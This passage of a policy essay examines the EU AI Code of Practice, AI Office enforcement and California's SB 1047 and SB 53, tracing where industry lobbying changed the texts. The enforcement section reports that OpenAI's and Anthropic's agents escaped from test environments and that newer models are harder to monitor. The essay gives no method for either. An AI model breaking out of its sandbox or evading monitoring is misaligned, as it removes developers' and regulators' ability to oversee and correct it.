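The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the planned date. Industry appears to have lost on two of these points. The Commission's current list of dangers still includes loss of control and mass-casualty weapons, the kind of future risks Hugging Face wanted ranked lower. The Code also kept outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November 2026 that developers of very capable models have to use external experts to test them, and called this an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). However, the Act's clause on evaluation does not mention outsiders, so a company that has not signed the Code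 has some room to argue that it does not have to use them.

### Did the companies weaken it?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, used interviews and lobby papers to investigate the drafting. They found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, Euronews reported. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the firms that the groups say had privileged access. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* makes a similar complaint that, in the last months of drafting, the Commission gave a few leading US companies access that other participants did not have.

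The claim about access is well supported. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions "provider workshops" in its introduction, alongside the survey and working groups that were open to others. It also says that feedback led to "substantial changes", but that feedback came from civil society and academics as well as companies, and the drafters did not attribute the removal of the performance indicators to anyone. Industry influence is likely, because companies had complained, the change was one they wanted, and the process gave them extra meetings, but this does not prove that they influenced any one clause.

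The Commission openly acknowledged the companies' role in designing the code. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Virkkunen as saying when the code came out, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." She was trying to persuade companies to sign, so she had good reason to stress how well it suited them, but that is still a strange way to recommend a safety rule.

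The drafters gave way on some points but not all. The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security and two on transparency and copyright, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The 16 applied only to the few developers with systemic-risk models, which also had the best access.

### Who signed and who refused

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Many of the 21 are smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The number of signatures is a poor measure of the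 safety chapter's reach, because that chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

The Commission promised companies that signed the code of practice less administrative work and more legal certainty, and signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Signing was voluntary, but companies that refused still had to obey the Act and work out for themselves how to prove that they complied. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

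Meta refused to sign, and its confidential paper is the best evidence of why, although the paper concerned the second draft, which the drafters later loosened. More surprisingly, xAI signed only the chapter on catastrophic risks, and must now show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. So for xAI, at least, the catastrophe provisions were not the obstacle. Its safety framework and overall record earned some of the lowest marks in the assessments of voluntary commitments, which suggests that signing the chapter did not look very demanding.

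### What the Omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. In its account of the proposal, the Commission said that consultations during 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the package with the companies' lobbying article by article and claimed that it reflected Big Tech's key messages, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) reported. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of multinationals. SOMO does not give a separate figure for AI.

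The amendments took effect in July 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. They also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The Omnibus delay did not change the systemic-risk rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during negotiations that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and those powers began on schedule. Any gains industry made from the Omnibus therefore mostly concerned everyday harms, such as discrimination in hiring. The Act already contained a separate delay for older models. As Hill (2025) explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission can enforce the rules against models that were on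 the market before August 2025 only from August 2027.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order corrective measures. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

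The office that holds these powers is small, with 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

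Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests.

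Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, Virkkunen said, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason, she told ECO and other journalists, is that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Reporting deadlines can't fix that. The Commission now wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

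As of early November, Virkkunen still described formal investigations as a possible next step. Three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to use every measure available, up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those claims.

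The Commission may be unable to do any of that, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some experts therefore think the Act does not apply to these incidents. A Commission official, however, took the view that it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. If the experts are right, a developer could have no obligations under the Act over an escape during testing, however much damage it did.

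## California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered accidents during testing more clearly than the EU's AI Act does, because its duties began before training. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Several companies had written detailed letters about the bill, and Wiener changed the text while they were writing.

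### The bill in February and in August

The February version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any other model that performed about as well. Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. A developer that could exclude this possibility certified so under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Other developers had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance, accredit auditors and charge fees to cover its costs.

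The version that both chambers passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered fewer models but no longer offered that exemption. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

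SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious criminal conduct by a largely unsupervised model, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass", and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

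Before training a model, the bill required developers to secure it, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and publish their safety protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and they could not use or release it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of one. They had to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill protected employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers from retaliation for reporting violations, or for reporting a dangerous model even when their employer had broken no law. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

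Later amendments moved the audit requirement earlier but weakened it somewhat. The June version would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The final bill required an outside audit every year from 2026, but a bad report would not by itself have kept a model off the market.

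The rules on enforcement changed most. The February version of the bill let the Attorney General seek a fine for any violation, but a court could order a company to stop, or to delete a model, only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The final text applied that condition to fines instead of court orders. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups that sponsored the bill, argued that courts would still rarely grant such orders because existing California law requires a threat of irreparable injury (*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*).

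For a first violation, the bill allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations up to 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million, which are small compared with the damage from a critical harm. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap them.

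### What the opponents argued

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter and the relevant experts are scarce. It said that state laws would create a patchwork of rules, and that states could instead work on bias in hiring, deepfakes and the building of data centres. Altman had also asked the Senate for federal rules fifteen months earlier, but he had wanted a licensing agency. The bills in Congress that OpenAI now said it backed would have supported the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to computing resources for research and promoted AI education but, as OpenAI described them, would not have required developers to do anything.

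Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would, and said California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had followed OpenAI's reasoning. He was right that OpenAI criticised no specific provision in its letter. It mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would oversee them, but objected only to a state being in charge. However, Wiener was wrong to claim that OpenAI had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". OpenAI had said it supported "the intent behind some of its provisions".

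The bill already deferred to any federal law that preempted it, so OpenAI was asking California to defer to one that did not exist. The company also counted President Biden's short-lived executive order as federal progress.

OpenAI also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, though it did not name any office or project it would move. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm, made the same argument at greater length on 2 August. It listed technology companies that had moved their headquarters to other states or built large sites there, and noted that Apple and Meta had held AI products back from the EU. Wiener had told the firm that San Francisco "quickly came roaring back" and that Silicon Valley would stay important.

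Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz also disagreed about whether developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. Wiener maintained that it applied to developers outside the state. Andreessen Horowitz replied that courts presume state laws do not apply beyond state borders, and that the bill's text required no link to California. The firm also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, which is harder to sustain if the bill does not apply outside California.

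Other opponents thought the law was coming too soon. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote that it would "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. House Science Committee Democrats made a similar point about safety standards and evaluations to the Assembly's Speaker. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Google sent Wiener its concerns, Reuters reported (Nidumolu, in *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill amid worries about innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

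The lack of standards is a good reason not to let a state agency prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason to have no law. Most of the large American developers had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish their own frameworks, and the final bill mostly required them to do that and then take reasonable care. Wiener answered the objection about duplication by saying that Congress had not acted.

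NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called harms such as mass-casualty weapons "theoretical" because nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause such harm. Wiener pointed out after the veto that the companies building these models acknowledge the risks. A legislature that may act only on harms that have already happened also cannot prevent the first catastrophe.

In June, the start-up funder Y Combinator and more than 100 start-ups argued that responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". Google and Microsoft had made a similar argument in Brussels. The investor Andreessen Horowitz added that the bill would apply to start-ups, although Wiener said it covered only models costing over $100 million.

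The firm had found a real gap in the fine-tuning rule, which had no minimum cost until Wiener added the $10 million floor two weeks later. Its other arguments were weak. It cited start-ups that had raised more than $100 million, but a company can raise that much without spending it on training one model. It also cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence that the bill would soon cover many more. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and their developers had trained those three from scratch.

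Andreessen Horowitz also objected to the perjury clause. It argued that executives would have to swear to estimates of the likelihood and size of a catastrophe, and that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk. Wiener had called the firm's talk of criminal liability misleading, and the firm conceded that perjury requires wilful conduct, but he removed the clause anyway. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes him as saying the August amendments "addressed core concerns from industry leaders". The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some observers thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

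### Anthropic's fifteen requests

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it listed, and said it "may or may not" support a bill with only some of them. It made six main requests, which come first in the table, and nine that it called minor.

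| Anthropic's request in July | The final text | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders possible for any violation | Partly |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Listed as a factor | Yes |
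| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the compute threshold | Division abolished, but the agency also issues guidance and binding audit rules under a nine-member board | Partly |
| Drop the rule on uniform prices | Dropped | Yes |
| Drop customer checks by computing providers | Kept | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Still covers any breach of the safety duties, and dangerous models generally | No |
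| Expect less exact and reproducible tests | Specific tests recorded before release instead of before training, but still in enough detail to replicate | Partly |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model early | "Reasonable evaluation" exempt from the duties before use | Yes |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Removed | Yes |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and cut the catch-all clause | Catch-all kept; safety duties yield only where they conflict with a federal contract | No |
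| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Published, but the Attorney General also gets a copy and can see the full text | Partly |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Still covered, but they can use the developer's own reporting process | Partly |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | More than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly |
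| Replace deletion of a model with a few highly secured copies | Deletion no longer named as a remedy; nothing about secured copies | Partly |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | No |

Anthropic therefore got four of its requests in full and seven in part. This fits how it described the new bill, as "halfway between our suggested version and the original".

Reuters reported that Wiener relied partly on Anthropic's input for these changes. Anthropic's influence is clearest in the reasonable-care clause, which lists the quality of a developer's protocol as the first factor, as the company had proposed three weeks earlier. But Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury clause, and Calvin credits start-ups as well as larger companies for the removal of uniform pricing. In June, before Anthropic's letter, the Assembly committee recorded Wiener's commitment to keep working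 on enforcement and whistleblower protection, so Anthropic probably influenced what replaced the old enforcement system more than the decision to change it.

The final bill was softer than Anthropic had asked on one point. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to act before any harm occurred if a company lied about its safety protocol. Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek a court order against such a company, but could seek the percentage fine only once there was harm or an imminent threat. Silicon Republic therefore overstated the change when it reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

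On 21 August, the day OpenAI announced its opposition, Amodei wrote to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) now judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it added that "we are not certain of this". It thought a company like itself could manage the compliance burden. It still worried that the state's audit rules could bring back detailed requirements, and that the Attorney General could use court orders too freely. Anthropic never said in the letter that it supported the bill, and it did not campaign for Newsom to sign it.

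### Punishing a catastrophe or preventing one

Anthropic mainly argued for deterrence over what it called "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state sets a safety standard and punishes a company that falls short, even if nobody has been hurt. Under Anthropic's approach, a company would write and publish its own safety protocol, and the state would check only that the protocol existed and that the company was honest about it. If a weakness in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if a terrorist or a customer had also played a part.

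Anthropic had practical reasons for this. Its senior staff had spent months on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. A state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong tests and be slow to correct them. Companies know more about their models than an agency would, so Anthropic wanted to give them a reason to use that knowledge.

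It also responded to the start-ups that wanted only the abuser to be responsible, arguing that a developer has a duty to try to prevent misuse because it can train a model to refuse. Courts don't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its laptop, because the maker can't prevent that.

The difficulty is that a company can pay only so much in damages. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. Plaintiffs would also have to prove that a weakness in the protocol contributed to the disaster, perhaps after the disaster had destroyed the evidence.

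Anthropic counted it as an advantage of deterrence that honest sceptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against dangers they don't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". This is an argument against deterrence, because the peril would fall mostly on other people. The developers a safety law most needs to reach are those that don't believe a catastrophe is possible, and the prospect of paying for one will not deter them.

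Deterrence may still be better than a bad rulebook. If regulators in 2024 had required the wrong tests, every developer would have spent its safety budget on passing them. The final bill combined the two approaches by letting companies write their own protocols while barring them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Amodei's remaining complaints were mostly about the preventive part, but he accepted that prescriptive rules could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", or from about August 2026. By then Anthropic had drafted its own federal bill, which included a power to block a model.

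### Dissent inside the industry

Some employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers and signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. The Assembly committee opened its analysis of the bill with a passage from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that current and former OpenAI staff had published in June. The passage included the warning that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", though the letter did not address SB 1047 itself. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left a senior AI post at Google, called Wiener's approach "very sensible".

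Axios reported that Elon Musk cautiously supported the bill, even though his own company, xAI, was building large models. His support was consistent with his earlier position, since he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, but Musk's support made it harder for them to claim that everyone who understood the technology opposed the bill.

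### Open-weight models

Developers of open models raised a more serious objection than the warnings about companies leaving. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot monitor the copies, switch them off or stop someone from removing their safeguards. The February bill's definition of a "full shutdown" included copies and derivative models, which alarmed people who build on downloaded models. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* notes that amendments in June addressed this. The final text covered only the copies that a developer controlled. The Assembly committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

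That solved the shutdown problem but not the liability problem. The original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model posed no unreasonable risk, unless someone had fine-tuned the model heavily enough to become its new developer. The committee doubted that this was possible. A leaked estimate puts GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI says that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, can begin to change a model's behaviour, which is 65 million times less data. Someone could therefore undo a model's safeguards with far less fine-tuning than it would take to shift responsibility to them.

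Meta therefore had a point when it complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) also wrote to Wiener on 8 August. They shared the bill's goal of responsible development but asked him to change the bill so that it would not harm the open-source community.

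Fortune (2024) reported in July that Wiener dismissed opponents' claims that the bill was vague and would stifle open source, and called it "a light touch, basic safety bill". He made further concessions in August. Under the final text, which also included the $10 million floor, a developer was not responsible if its model had not materially helped to cause the harm.

The bill would still have restricted open release, and for some models that was surely the purpose. If someone can spend a few thousand dollars to turn a published model into a competent guide to making a biological weapon, publishing the weights is dangerous. The bill would have stopped that release, and it should have. The harm would have come from less clear cases. Courts would have had to interpret "unreasonable risk", and a cautious company might have withheld a harmless model to avoid finding out what the phrase meant.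 Small businesses and researchers would then have lost a model they could use for free. The Chamber's concern for small firms makes sense on this ground, but the bill would not have regulated them directly.

### Regulation by model size

Newsom's (2024) main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* was different. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He warned that a law aimed at the large models could give the public "a false sense of security".

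Newsom was right that size is a rough measure of danger. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold but not its $100 million minimum cost, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law. As computing gets cheaper, even a model trained with 10^26 operations could have fallen below that minimum. The Assembly committee had noticed this and thought the legislature might one day have to lower the figure. But the minimum was there to protect start-ups, so removing it would have answered Newsom's objection while confirming Andreessen Horowitz's warning that the bill would hurt them.

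A gap of this kind is a reason to extend the bill to more models, not to veto it. Newsom also complained that the bill covered too much, because it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. Companies had made the same argument in Europe, and it applies to catastrophic risk no better in California than it did there.

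The bill required a developer to test and secure a model as a whole. It did not regulate basic functions, so a business that used the model to summarise emails had no duties under it.

### Did lobbying cause the veto?

Newsom rejected two of the opponents' main arguments. To people who said there was no problem to solve, or that California had no role in national security risks from AI, he replied, "I disagree." He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The argument for federal control, on which OpenAI had based its letter, did not persuade him, or at least he didn't want to adopt it in public.

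Newsom did accept other arguments that industry had used. He worried that the bill would harm innovation, and like the opponents Fortune had interviewed in July, he preferred rules based on how people use AI. But companies were not the only ones making these arguments. Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and other Democratic members of Congress from California had publicly criticised the bill, and Newsom, also a Democrat, could have been persuaded by them without hearing from a lobbyist. The companies may have lobbied these members too, so their opposition doesn't rule out industry influence, but it makes any influence harder to trace.

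Some circumstances suggest that industry influenced the veto. TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence 'Safety' Bill* reports that Newsom hinted at a veto while speaking at a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He also turned for advice on new rules to Fei-Fei Li, a respected researcher who had opposed the bill and whose start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, Fortune (2024) reported after the veto.

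In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". The bill had used a compute threshold since February, so Newsom's office had almost seven months to object to it. His staff may have seen no point in negotiating over a bill that might not pass, or the threshold may not have been the real reason for the veto. Teri Olle, whose group Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", but cited no meeting, message or donation as evidence.

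At most, the evidence supports the claim that industry opposition made the veto easier. Newsom could reject the bill knowing that OpenAI, Google, Meta, the Chamber and prominent members of his own party opposed it, and that Anthropic would say only that it was probably worth having. The companies' effect on the amendments is much better documented. Wiener made concessions on perjury, pricing, the new agency and fines, but they did not win over most of the companies or the governor. Newsom promised to keep working on the issue, and the expert group he set up with Li helped lead to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

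## California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California at Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group endorsed an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers would keep managing the risks of their own models, but they would have to disclose enough for outsiders to check what they were doing. The group pointed to the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about the dangers of their models. The group discussed public safety documents, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy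 Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).

For the first half of 2025, Wiener's new bill, SB 53, included only protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Wiener then added the working group's main ideas. The Senate approved the expanded bill 29 to 8 when it came back in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

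SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047. It did not require them to take reasonable care, keep the ability to shut a model down, or hold back a dangerous one. "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill," Wiener told the Assembly's privacy committee on 16 July, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

### What the law requires

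Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as the companies above both thresholds. The main duties are:

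- **Safety framework.** A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons.
- **Transparency report.** Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, by the day of release. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
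- **Internal use.** A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- **Incidents.** Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
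- **Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

A large developer that breaks these disclosure rules, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in that class, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

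SB 53 penalises a company for failing to publish, report or keep its commitments, and adds no new liability for the harm itself. San Francisco Public Press therefore misread the law when it divided the maximum penalty by 50 casualties to get $20,000 per life. The maximum of $1 million is still small. A company that would save more than that by ignoring its framework has little financial reason to follow it, though it would have to worry about its reputation and about repeated violations.

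### How the bill shrank

The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups wrote to legislators in July, taking an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53 and listing the changes they wanted. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025) reproduces much of the letter, so their requests can be compared with the law.

| Trade groups' request in July | The law | Met? |
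|---|---|---|
| Judge a model's risk, not its developer's size | Heavier duties still depend on revenue | No |
| Do not let the Attorney General decide which companies are covered | The Department of Technology makes recommendations and the legislature decides | Yes |
| Simplify and narrow the definitions of danger | "Dangerous capabilities" folded into "catastrophic risk", and some incidents count only if someone is hurt | Yes |
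| Require less detail about safety practices | Developers describe their approach instead of giving "specific detail" | Yes |
| Accept existing model cards instead of a new transparency report | A model card with the required information is enough | Yes |
| Protect contractors under a separate label, without calling them employees | Contractors lose protection altogether | More than asked |
| Punish only deliberate or reckless falsehoods | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | Partly |
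| Allow more time to investigate incidents | Still 15 days, but developers may amend a report later | Partly |
| Exempt developers from responsibility for other people's modifications | No clear exemption | No |
| Allow redaction of any confidential or proprietary information | Only for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal compliance | No |
| Give companies 60 days to correct a violation | No such period | No |

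The trade groups therefore got at least what they wanted on five points and part of what they wanted on two more. The privacy committee wrote, in general terms, that the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, attributes the change to less detailed disclosure partly to the technology industry.

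Some changes went beyond the July letter. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, although the trade groups still called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error". The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, but they had to send the state confidential summaries. The law also preempts city and county regulation of frontier models.

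One definition became stricter. In July, the bill counted a risk as catastrophic only if it threatened more than 100 people. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener where he had found that number, and the final text lowered it to 50.

The change to incident reporting did more damage. The July text required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, but the law requires a report only if the access results in death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. A report made after somebody is hurt mostly helps the authorities investigate an attack that a report at the time of the theft might have helped them prevent. The legislature could have excluded trivial breaches without making reporting depend on death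 or injury.

### Who had the audits removed?

Bauer-Kahan's committee had added third-party audits to the bill in July over technology companies' objections (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to all relevant material. The auditor would have assessed whether the company had substantially followed its own framework and whether any part of the framework was too vague to judge compliance. The Attorney General would have received a short summary.

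The audit was modest because it did not assess whether the framework was any good. But checking for vagueness was a good choice, since a company cannot easily break promises as vague as those Stelling and colleagues had found in most frameworks. An auditor who pointed out the vague passages every year would have made them embarrassing for the company.

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber told the committee that her organisation was "heavily concerned" about the clause. She argued that nobody understood the technology better than the developers, so a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make it safer. Developers do know their models best, but they also have the strongest reason to overlook a problem that would delay a release. Companies in other industries don't audit their own accounts because they would have a similar conflict of interest.

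The Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Newsom on 12 August to veto the bill in its current form. It had "major concerns" about the audits, including their feasibility and privacy risks. It also complained that New York's pending bill required audits, though Daylami had told the committee a month earlier that the New York bill, as passed, did not require them.

The feasibility objection had some merit in 2025, when few firms could have audited a frontier developer. But the committee had already addressed it by delaying the audit requirement until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Removing the requirement also removed much of the incentive to build that industry. The CCIA raised a similar objection when an audit requirement came up in Illinois in 2026, and its state policy director asked the state to study feasibility first (Stokes, 2026).

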